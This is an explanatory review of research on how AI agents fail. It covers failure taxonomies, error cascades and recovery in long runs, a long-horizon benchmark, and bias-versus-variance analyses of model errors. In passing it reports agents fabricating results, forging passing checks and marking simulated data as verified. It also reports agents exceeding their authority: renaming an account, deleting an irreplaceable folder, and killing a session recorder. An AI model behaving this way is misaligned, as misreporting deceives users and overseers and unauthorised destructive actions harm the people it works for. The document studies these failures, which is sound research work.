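Li and colleagues drew their first list of failure types from 397 failures described in research papers. They then tested and extended it on 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, the site where programmers publish code and report problems with it. To find these episodes, they searched public reports and proposed fixes, narrowed about 7,000 results to 995 candidates, and found usable failures in 467. A language model split each discussion into single faults before anyone assigned labels, and 301 of the 467 discussions yielded several episodes.

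### Why papers and GitHub disagree

The two collections look very different under the same labels.

| Share of each collection | Papers | GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arose while carrying out the work | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Arose during planning | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Involved actuation | 17.4% | 65.5% |
| Involved reasoning | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| External API or tool failure | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Tool misuse | 2.8% | 14.9% |
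| Planning failure, as a specific type | 8.1% | 0.7% |

Li and colleagues describe the contrast between the two collections as a difference in visibility, because neither is a random sample of what agents do. They reject the conclusion that researchers worry about planning while real agents mostly fail when they act.

A failed call to an outside service leaves an error message that a developer can paste into a report. A poor plan may only produce a mediocre result, and the developer may never learn that a better plan existed. Even a developer who notices may not report it, since there is no obvious line of code to fix. An absence of planning failures on GitHub could therefore mean that they were rare, or that nobody saw or reported them. Researchers have different reasons for choosing which failures to write about, and a paper about a broken login would be hard to publish.

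The search terms may have widened the gap. Both searches used words such as "failure", "error" and "bug", but the GitHub search also included "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", which describe trouble during execution. The execution stage accounted for 51% to 89% of the GitHub records, depending on the family of search queries, compared with 31% for the papers.

The difference between the two collections stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points when the researchers dropped the ten largest code repositories, capped how many episodes each repository could contribute, or merged repeated mentions, so a few busy projects don't explain it. It was 47 points when they compared GitHub with only the papers that studied language-model agents empirically. These checks make the difference reliable, but they can't establish its cause, because a difference caused by biased reporting would also pass them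 all.

The source labels also undercut the simple reading. In the cell for actuation during execution, which holds 65% of the GitHub episodes, 61% of the failures were non-agentic, meaning that they came from the services and software around the agent. We learn little from an outside service going down about whether a model fails differently when it has more autonomy. The evidence also predates most current agents, since the GitHub searches ended in August 2025.

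### The renamed account under each scheme

The table applies the published definitions to the run with the renamed account. The last row follows the coding by Wang and colleagues, whose classification records where an error enters and what causes it to persist in later steps.

| Scheme | Likely label | Repair it suggests | What the repair leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAST | Task derailment, unaware of termination conditions, incomplete verification | A limit on waiting, and a check that the message reached Alex | The account keeps the wrong name |
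| Microsoft | Excessive agency | Narrower permissions and a fixed identity for the agent | The question may still go to the wrong person |
| Roig | Acting without grounding | An instruction to search the directory first, and to report back if Alex is missing | The agent can still rename accounts |
| Li and colleagues | Three agentic failures, in reasoning, actuation and self-regulation | A check on the plan, a check on the recipient and a retry limit | The administrator rights |
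| Wang and colleagues | A wrong decision that exceeded the agent's authority | A list of permitted actions, fixed at the start | The agent may still not find Alex |

MAST's labels mostly fit the end of the run, where the waiting is easy to see. A limit on waiting would have cut about 80 turns and changed little else. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misaddressed message, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues complain that a label such as "task derailment" doesn't show where the error entered or which control could have caught it, and this run supports their criticism.

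In Microsoft's scheme, "excessive agency" fits the run better than the more obvious label, "user impersonation". Excessive agency covers an agent with too little scoping that acts beyond what people expect of it, and it needs no attacker. The whitepaper's example is an agent that dismisses an underperforming employee after a manager asks it for advice about them. User impersonation concerns an agent that passes for a human without disclosing what it is, and nothing in the account of the run suggests that anyone was fooled. "Agent impersonation" requires a malicious new agent, and "incorrect permissions" involves an attacker who exploits those permissions.

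Roig's scheme could classify this failure in more than one way. The agent chose to rename an account without searching the directory for Alex, which is acting without grounding. One could also call it over-helpfulness, since the agent supplied an "Alex Turner" much as DeepSeek supplied a company, but that label fits less well because DeepSeek had checked that the company was missing.

Li and colleagues' scheme labels each fault separately, so this run gets three labels. The agent made a bad decision when it renamed the account (reasoning), sent the message to the wrong recipient (actuation), and failed to react to silence during the long wait (self-regulation). An annotator who treated the run as one failure would have to choose the renaming, because the defect entered there. Someone could also argue for a mixed source, because whoever set up the chat gave the agent administrator rights.

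A developer could reasonably adopt several of these repairs. Removing the administrator rights would have prevented the only lasting damage, and having the agent look Alex up first would probably have helped most in finishing the task. Neither repair follows from the most visible symptom. Undoing the damage would also take more than resetting the agent, because restoring its earlier memory would not change the account's name back.

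### What carries over from chat

Most categories for chat systems have some counterpart in these schemes, although the match is often loose.

| Chat failure | Nearest agent categories | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confabulation | Hallucinations (Microsoft), acting without grounding (Roig), none in MAST | Splits according to what the model invented |
| Silent mismatch | Misinterpretation of instructions (Microsoft), failing to ask for clarification (MAST) | Survives, but the agent acts on the misreading |
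| Drift | Task derailment (MAST) | Survives |
| Death spiral | Step repetition (MAST), self-regulation (Li and colleagues) | Survives, with error messages in place of a user's corrections |
| Walkaway | Premature termination, unaware of termination conditions (MAST) | Splits into stopping too early and too late |
| Sycophancy | None in MAST or Microsoft's first version | Mostly disappears from the list |

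Confabulation splits into the most kinds of failure. In Roig's traces, models invented table names, program files, column values and whole answers. When asked to copy seven lines from a text, Maverick once wrote placeholders such as "Line 5 content" into the output file. On another task, it failed to get its program working, proposed a "hypothetical" average age of 35.5, and saved that as the result. All of these would count as unsupported statements in a chat taxonomy.

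When an agent makes up a detail, it matters a great deal whether anything contradicts it. If a model guesses the name of a table that doesn't exist, the database returns an error, and the model often recovers. If it makes the same kind of confabulation about a region's code, guessing "SW" when no row has that code, the query runs without an error and returns 0, which looks like an answer.

The schemes don't include sycophancy, but this is probably a gap in the schemes rather than evidence that agents aren't sycophantic. MAST's annotators studied conversations among models, and Microsoft's team mostly looked for attacks and harms, so neither group was well placed to notice an agent adopting its user's mistaken theory.

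The added failures come from things that a plain chat system lacks. An agent with tools can choose the wrong one or pass it malformed arguments, and the tool can go down. An agent with permissions can take actions that exceed its authority. An agent also has to decide when its task is finished, whereas a chat user decides that by reading the reply. Memory is a less clear case because a few earlier AI systems already had it. For that reason, Bryan and colleagues classify memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions that the system later recalls, as an existing failure.

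Working with other agents adds the most categories, including withheld information, false identities and majority votes rigged with extra agents. Some of these categories have precedents in chat. For example, an agent that ignores another agent's correction fails in much the same way as a chat system that ignores a correction from its user.

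## What happens to a mistake during a long run?

A mistake in a chat system can be confined to one reply, but in an agent's run it affects later steps through the record the model works from and any files the model has changed.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a GPT-5 agent that had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was. A successful move also prints nothing, so the agent assumed the command had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. No error appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work with the version-control program Git and got the message "not a git repository".

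This delay was unusually long, but the pattern is common. In 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). The median run lasted 27 steps. The second point depends on hindsight, since an agent that never recovered after it might still have been able to.

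### After the first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Of these, 1,851 were tasks in a command-line terminal (which they call "computer use"), 565 were repairs to real software projects, and 102 were analyses of biological data. Most of the models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, date from 2025.

Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that led away from every path that could still solve the task. Merely reading a file didn't count, because it commits the agent to nothing. A later step could lead back to such a path, which they call recovery, so a run with a mistake could still succeed. They then had a language model sort 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into a predefined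 list of 88 types, of which 78 occurred.

After the first mistake, agents recovered in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6% they carried on regardless, either by taking new actions or by declaring the task done. Agents that noticed the mistake had usually received an error message. They caught it in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken.

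The overall recovery rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Agents recovered in 72% of the software runs and 19% of the terminal runs, and about three-quarters of the runs with a first mistake were terminal runs. The average would have been much higher with more software repair tasks.

These figures also leave out 588 failed runs, or 43% of all failures, in which annotators found no single step where the run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually, so looking for the first mistake would not explain them.

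### Root errors and cascades

A root error is a new mistake, while a cascade error follows from an earlier one. In the website example, the root error was assuming that the move had worked. The failed Git command would be a cascade error, because the command was fine and only the folder was wrong.

The table shows the four largest families of mistakes that Rahman and colleagues found. The last column is each family's size multiplied by its share of root errors.

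| Family | Share of all mistakes | Root errors within the family | Approximate number of root errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action, such as an invalid command or a repeated step | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning, such as a strategy that can't work | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment, such as relying on a missing program | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |

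Invalid actions are common largely because one false belief can produce many of them. An agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed may try to run it five times, and each attempt counts as an invalid action. Teaching the agent to write better commands would not help, because it would still assume the program is installed.

But action errors are so common that they still include more root errors than any other family. First mistakes are better evidence that failures start with other kinds of error, since 46% of them were errors of planning or reasoning and 24% were errors of action.

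Inherited mistakes also make up a larger share of all mistakes later in a run. Root errors, which don't stem from an earlier mistake, fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A language model labeled each mistake as root or cascade, and a second model agreed with it only fairly well, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

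### The arithmetic of error streaks

Mistakes also tend to come in streaks. In the software repair runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, or about 14 times as often. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%, or about 11 times as often.

A round example shows how much such a ratio matters. Suppose that a step after a correct one is wrong 6% of the time, an illustrative figure, and that a step after a wrong one is 12 times likelier to be wrong, or 72%. Let *w* be the share of steps that are wrong in the long run. Streaks must start about as often as they end, so:

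0.06 × (1 − *w*) = 0.28 × *w*

This gives *w* = 0.06 / 0.34, or about 18%. Each wrong step has a 28% chance of being the last in its streak, so the average streak lasts 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6 steps. If every step had a 6% chance of being wrong whatever came before it, only 6% of steps would be wrong, and the average streak would last 1.06 steps.

The same calculation with the measured rates comes close to the share of wrong steps that the annotators actually marked.

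| | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step | Wrong steps, calculated | Wrong steps, counted | Average streak, calculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustration | 6% | 72% | 18% | – | 3.6 steps |
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 1.7 steps |
| Terminal tasks | 5.3% | 58.1% | 11.2% | 10.9% | 2.4 steps |

The measured streaks are short, but a false belief can last much longer. Once the website agent was in the wrong folder, each page it wrote could still have been good, so an annotator might mark those steps as correct even though none of them could lead to a working site.

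This helps explain why about 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that annotators had marked as correct. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent. Some may count as silent only because annotators marked no mistake anywhere in the run, so it necessarily ended on a "correct" step.

### Does one mistake cause the next?

Hard tasks produce more mistakes than easy ones, so the streaks alone don't show that one mistake causes another. Suppose that half of all tasks produce no mistakes, and that in the other half each step has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. If both halves have the same number of steps, then across all tasks a step is wrong 9% of the time after a correct step and 20% of the time after a wrong one, even though no mistake affects any other. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, 55% of the software and terminal runs had no wrong steps, so differences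 in difficulty probably explain some of the 11-fold and 14-fold ratios.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs had used, and counted a call to any other tool as off the path. One off-path call more than doubled the chance that the next call would also be off the path, raising it by 22.7 percentage points. This effect is much smaller than 11-fold, but the two measures differ because an unusual tool call isn't necessarily a mistake.

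The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from an experiment by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with an assigned number. The model then received one word per turn and had to keep a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

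The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even some models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a correct history, did worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the pattern of mistakes, as training to predict text would encourage. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

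Reasoning may therefore stop a model from imitating its own earlier mistakes, at least on simple sums. But a mistake can still spread when the model reasons sensibly from a false premise, as when GPT-5, a reasoning model, built a whole website in the wrong folder.

### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Agents repairing software usually solved the task, even though they never acknowledged their first mistake in 76% of runs. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their first mistake but rarely solved the task. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software projects often have tests that expose mistakes and confirm repairs, but many terminal tasks have nothing comparable.

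Within each kind of task, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed. Terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't.

Feedback is a plausible but incomplete explanation. Rahman and colleagues counted a mistake as noticed even if an error message had prompted the agent, so in most of the software runs that recovered, the agent never acknowledged the mistake, even after a test failed. Agents may often fix mistakes without mentioning them. The first mistakes in software repair may also have been easier to recover from, and the study didn't vary the feedback while keeping the task the same.

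Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, varied the feedback by inserting faults into agents' tools. There were 1,920 trials with six models. After an explicit error message, agents flagged a problem 91.3% of the time, but after a wrong value in the right format they did so only 58.8% of the time. Agents also reported problems 26.8% of the time when there were none, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms. Asking the agents to check after every call didn't close the gap between the two kinds of fault.

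Newer models still struggle to repair their mistakes. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected failed runs on a simulated desktop with several applications. They restored each run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive error and let the same model continue. GPT 5.5 rescued 22% of these runs and Claude Opus 4.8 24%. These figures are not comparable with the 30.5% above, because they cover only runs the model had already failed. From a clean start, GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks.

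In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and made up charges instead. The false figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into a draft post. If the agent had then noticed the problem in the post and corrected it only there, which Hu and colleagues call "symptom patching", the memo would still have been wrong.

One experiment used hints to separate noticing a mistake from finding it. Without a hint, the recovery rate across GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 was 18% of attempts. Telling the models that there was an error somewhere raised the rate to 24%, and telling them where it was raised it to 37%. Finding the error was therefore a bigger obstacle than knowing that one existed, but the models still failed in most attempts when they were told where it was.

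The problem was worse when the error had started in a different application. Across all six models, agents went back to that application in 33% of attempts without a hint and 93% when told the error's location. After going back, they completed the task only about one time in ten. Three of the six models were weak at these tasks even from a clean start, which partly explains the low rate.

No model recovered from a point 25 steps after the error, when the harness had already dropped the relevant screenshot from the model's context. Hu and colleagues see the lost screenshot as a main cause. They may be right, but only about 20 of the 180 attempts at 25 steps came from the three strongest models, and the other models almost never recovered at 20 steps either.

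### Evidence that agents didn't use

The agent that renamed its own account continued as if it had contacted Alex Turner. Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes that persisted in a similar way in 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems. They used a language model to read each run in full and identify the earliest fault that led to the failure.

These faults occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 40 runs the fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 25 it was a fabrication. Fabricated facts usually reached the final output within about five steps, while misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps.

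In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One agent responsible for checking results noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

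An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the fault. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

That complete lack of success was almost inevitable, because the sample contained only failed runs and the annotator looked for a fault that had survived to the end. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Agents had responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before the point of no recovery.

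Wang and colleagues use a simple model with invented numbers to show how much recovery could matter. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If agents never recover, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 64% survive. Without recovery, halving the rate of new errors raises survival only to about 31%.

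There is less agreement about when failures begin. Lee found no detectable difference in tool choice between successful and failed runs until after the halfway point, and concluded that failure is gradual. But comparing tool choice could easily miss an early mistake, because an agent that builds a website in the wrong folder uses the same tools as one that builds it in the right folder. Conversely, annotators who know that a run failed may be too ready to find an early cause. The language model that read the 95 runs placed the fault within one step of a pre-existing human label in 59% of the cases with both labels, and before the human label in most of the others.

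Some runs failed for reasons other than an agent's mistake. In 25 of the Magentic-One runs that a content filter cut short, the harness supplied the final answer. In the labels that came with the data, human annotators blamed the coordinator for 4 of these failures and another agent, most often the one browsing the web, for the other 21. Those agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but counting such runs as ordinary model failures would exaggerate how often agents ruin their own work.

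### Damage and fabrication behind a passing result

A run can also pass its final test after doing damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment with weeks of computation, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved. Another agent killed the process that was recording its session, and that run also counted as solved.

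A language model searched all the runs for unsafe actions and found 65. It classified all of them as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. In the ordinary step labeling, 54% of these actions had been marked correct, presumably because they didn't stop the agent from completing its task.

Such damage was rare among successful runs. Of roughly 1,150 solved runs, either 3 or 14 (about 0.3% or 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two language models judged them. These were benchmark tasks, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

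Some agents instead faked success by writing placeholder solutions, pretending to have finished a run, or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended tasks resembling scientific work, where no automatic test could expose the fake. One run counted as solved even though the agent had made up a result it was supposed to compute.

Fabrication often comes late in the chain of errors. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no recovery. More than half of a typical failed run comes after that point, but the median fabrication began exactly there, which suggests that agents often fabricate when they are stuck. The benchmark scored these runs as failures because it tested the final state of the machine, but a user who had only the agent's report could have taken them for successes.

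## Does the mix of failures change as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, so the agent will fail more often even if nothing else changes. It is harder to establish whether it also fails in different ways. Two studies from 2026 address this question. One sorts failed runs into types, and the other repeats the same tasks many times to check whether a model makes the same mistake each time.

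The mix can shift even when an agent makes every kind of mistake at a constant rate. Suppose an agent misreads the request in 2% of runs and gets 1% of its steps wrong. In 100 runs of five steps each, it will misread 2 requests and take 5 wrong steps, so misreadings are 29% of its mistakes. In 100 runs of fifty steps each, it will still misread 2 requests but take 50 wrong steps, so misreadings fall to 4% of its mistakes. The agent has no new weakness and is no worse at any single step, so a change in shares is weak evidence that long tasks produce a different kind of failure.

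### Lengthening tasks on purpose

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens short tasks in controlled steps. The paper measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, *H*\*, the smallest number of effective actions a perfect agent would need to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an *H*\* of 8, from the first search to the checkout.

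They lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one:

*H*\*(combined) = *H*₁\* + *H*₂\* + … + *H*ₖ\* + ε

Here ε is the extra work of switching between tasks and keeping track of them. One combined request on a shopping site was for customers' opinions of a brush, the cost of the user's latest cancelled order, and the cost of the latest pending order. If those parts took 5, 3 and 3 actions and the extra work took 1 more, *H*\* would be 12.

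The tasks cover websites, a computer's command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted them in 3,132 recorded runs and failed in 1,995.

Success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% at successive lengths. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96% to 4%.

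That fall is too steep to come only from having more chances to make the same independent mistakes. According to the project page for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, the robot jobs join at most five tasks. A model that completes 93% of single tasks should complete about 0.93⁵, or roughly 70%, of five-task jobs if the tasks don't interfere with one another. But they do interfere. In one published example, the model's plan sends an arm to a second cube while the gripper is still holding the first, a mistake that isn't possible in a job with one cube.

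So longer tasks can create new situations in which models fail. Whether these count as new types of failure depends on the labels, and the label "planning error" covers this case.

### Seven categories and one label per run

Wang, Bai and colleagues use seven categories. They mark four as common in short tasks too and three as mostly specific to long ones.

| Category | What goes wrong | In short tasks |
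| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Something changes or a command fails, and the agent can't cope or doesn't notice | Common |
| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it | Common |
| False assumption | The agent treats an unchecked belief as fact | Common |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps, the wrong order or the wrong action | Common |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops following an earlier instruction that is still in its context | Rare |
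| Memory limitation | Earlier information no longer fits in the agent's context | Rare |
| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an early mistake | Rare |

The two memory categories overlap, because the paper's longer definition of catastrophic forgetting also includes instructions that have dropped out of the context, which would otherwise count as memory limitation.

The categories can overlap. An agent might forget a constraint, make a bad plan as a result and then build on that plan for twenty steps. Under the prompt on the project page for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, the language model that labels the failures must pick one primary type and the step where the failure first occurs. The published shares therefore count one label per run, and they probably understate any category that tends to occur alongside another.

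This may explain why history error accumulation accounts for only 0.1% of the command-line failures, or about one run, and for none elsewhere. Other studies of long runs find that later mistakes very often follow from earlier ones, but an annotator who has to name the first thing that went wrong will usually name the original mistake rather than the later errors that built up from it.

One of the published examples of accumulating errors is also doubtful. An agent was counting error messages in log files when it abruptly switched to counting the files in the system folder /etc. Wang, Bai and colleagues interpret this as a gradual drift away from the task, but agents make the same switch in at least two of the paper's other command-line examples. Something the tasks or prompts share seems a more likely cause than a build-up of small errors.

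### What the shares show

Wang, Bai and colleagues mainly conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, a "structural shift in failure composition". Their published figures don't show this shift because they pool failures from tasks of every length.

| Domain | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other large categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Websites | 582 of 767 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
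| Command line | 1,282 of 2,146 | 36.7% | Instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
| Databases | 53 of 84 | 79.3% | False assumption 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 78 of 135 | 94.9% | None |

Showing that the mix changes would require comparing failures on short tasks with failures on long ones. For websites and the command line, the researchers started only from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already completed in a baseline run. That was a sensible way to study when success collapses, but it means the shortest tasks would have produced few failures to compare with those on longer tasks.

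Planning errors are the largest category in every domain, partly because of how the agents work. On the robot tasks, the model writes a complete plan in advance and the simulator carries it out. The model never receives the result of a step, so it can't misread a result or forget an instruction halfway through, and almost any mistake it makes will be in the plan. The command-line agent issues one command at a time and reads the response, and its failures are far more varied.

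The mix of failures also depends heavily on the model. On the command-line tasks, 58% of GPT-5-mini's failures were planning errors and 25% were memory limitations, while Claude Sonnet 4's were mostly environment failures (44%) and instruction failures (23%). Across all domains, memory limitations accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2% of Claude's. It is hard to defend a general claim that memory failures dominate long tasks when two models from the same year differ this much on similar tasks. Newer models may have a different mix again.

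The exact percentages may be unreliable. Planning errors make up about 51% of all failures when summed from the figures by domain, but about 57% when summed from the figures by model. One caption also attributes the results to the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apparently by mistake.

### New types or more exposure?

The researchers classify planning errors as an old type of failure, so their growth would reflect greater exposure to that type. The three categories they consider rare in short tasks are better candidates for new types. Together, these make up at most about 15% of failures according to the figures for each model, or 28% according to the paper's main chart. Both limits are generous because they include false assumptions, which are common in short tasks.

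Memory limitation comes from the amount of text and doesn't require the model to act, so a long conversation can overflow a chat system's context just as a long task can overflow an agent's. It is still the strongest candidate for a new failure, since a short task can't cause it.

Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns. They argue that when simple tasks get longer, models fail because they make mistakes in execution, not because they can't reason. This is compatible with HORIZON's result on planning, though the two seem opposed. HORIZON left planning to the agent, while Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so planning could hardly fail. Longer tasks seem to cause more failures in whatever part of the work is left to the model, so the failures an experiment can find depend largely on its design.

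### The same mistake or a different one?

A label such as "planning error" doesn't show whether the agent would make the same error on another attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by running the same models on the same tasks at least 30 times. An agent that always fails in the same way might have learned the wrong goal or a false fact. If its failures differ each time, they are more like accidental slips.

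They split a model's error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual runs scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a set:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means that every mistake is consistent, and 1 means that every mistake is scatter.

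If a model answers a question with two possible answers, scoring 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and it is wrong in 40% of runs, its average score is 0.6.

- **Error:** the squared distance from 1, averaged over the runs, is 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.
- **Bias²:** the average score is 0.4 short of 1, and 0.4² = 0.16.
- **Variance:** the runs scatter around 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

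Error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40, or 0.6. If the model always got the question wrong, the error and the bias² would both be 1, so the variance and the error-incoherence would both be 0.

| Runs with a wrong answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

For a single question of this kind, error-incoherence is the share of runs in which the model succeeds. If a model's failure rate falls from 40% to 10%, its error-incoherence rises from 60% to 90%, even though users would find it more dependable.

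Over a set of questions, a model's error-incoherence can be at most 1 minus its error rate, but models with the same error rate can have different values. If a model gets each of two questions wrong half the time, its error-incoherence is 0.5. If it always misses one and never misses the other, its error rate is still 50%, but its error-incoherence is 0.

This arithmetic applies exactly to the study's coding tasks, where each software test either passes or fails. For most of the multiple-choice results, the models gave a probability for every option, and Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A squared-error version showed similar patterns.

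The idea resembles semantic entropy, which also detects answers that change between runs. Semantic entropy can be computed without an answer key, but bias can be measured only against a known correct result.

### Longer reasoning, more scatter

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired real software, and responded to questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would object to being disconnected. On one such question, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every sample, but Hägele and colleagues chose that example because it was among the most variable.

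Error-incoherence rose for every model as the average length of its reasoning about a question increased. On the coding tasks, it also rose with the number of actions. The size of the increase varied between models. On the coding tasks, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less.

On the coding tasks, errors generally became more frequent as runs got longer, which lowers the highest possible error-incoherence. The error rate alone would therefore tend to push error-incoherence down, so it doesn't explain this result. The mistakes must have spread across tests that the model sometimes passed.

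A more serious problem is that models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each question's answers into those shorter and longer than the median. The longer answers had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both groups. Splitting the coding runs by number of actions gave the same pattern.

This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but length still may not be the cause. A model may reason for longer in runs where it happens to be unsure, and that uncertainty would also make its answers vary. The questions may instead be responsible, if a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options but a long one can lead to any of them. On the coding tasks, the harness cut off runs after 250 messages or an hour and scored them as if the agent had changed nothing, which could add some variation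 among the longest runs.

A further experiment makes it less likely that longer reasoning causes error-incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning allowance, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning directly caused error-incoherence, the larger allowance should have increased it. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the larger allowance lets a model go back and correct itself. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be mainly a sign that a model is struggling.

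Averaging several attempts reduces scatter more reliably. In the two-answer example, averaging ten runs would leave the bias² at 0.16 but cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.024, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.60 to 0.13. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as the theory predicts. An agent can rarely use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a folder can't be repeated and averaged.

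### Do larger models make more consistent mistakes?

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as models got larger, but the results were very noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

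A rise in variance on hard questions may simply reflect improvement. A small model that always picks the same wrong answer to a question adds no variance, whereas a larger model that gets it right half the time adds a good deal. On easy questions, improvement can instead lower the variance, as occasional slips disappear and leave the few questions that the model misses every time.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with up to 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers interpret this as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. Variance has a different meaning here, because each model always made its most probable move. It came from 4,096 different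 starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem.

Their third line of evidence is an older survey in which some people ranked 60 entities, including animals, organisations and AI models, by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. But coherence in the survey meant how well an entity's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals, which the experiments did not measure.

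### What "incoherent" leaves out

From these results, Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the pseudonymous writer RobertM (2026) objects that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", while the experiments use a much narrower one. By the technical definition, a broken program that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. A model that fails a test once in a thousand runs has an error-incoherence of 0.999, a number that doesn't show how capable the model is or what it does in the other 999 runs.

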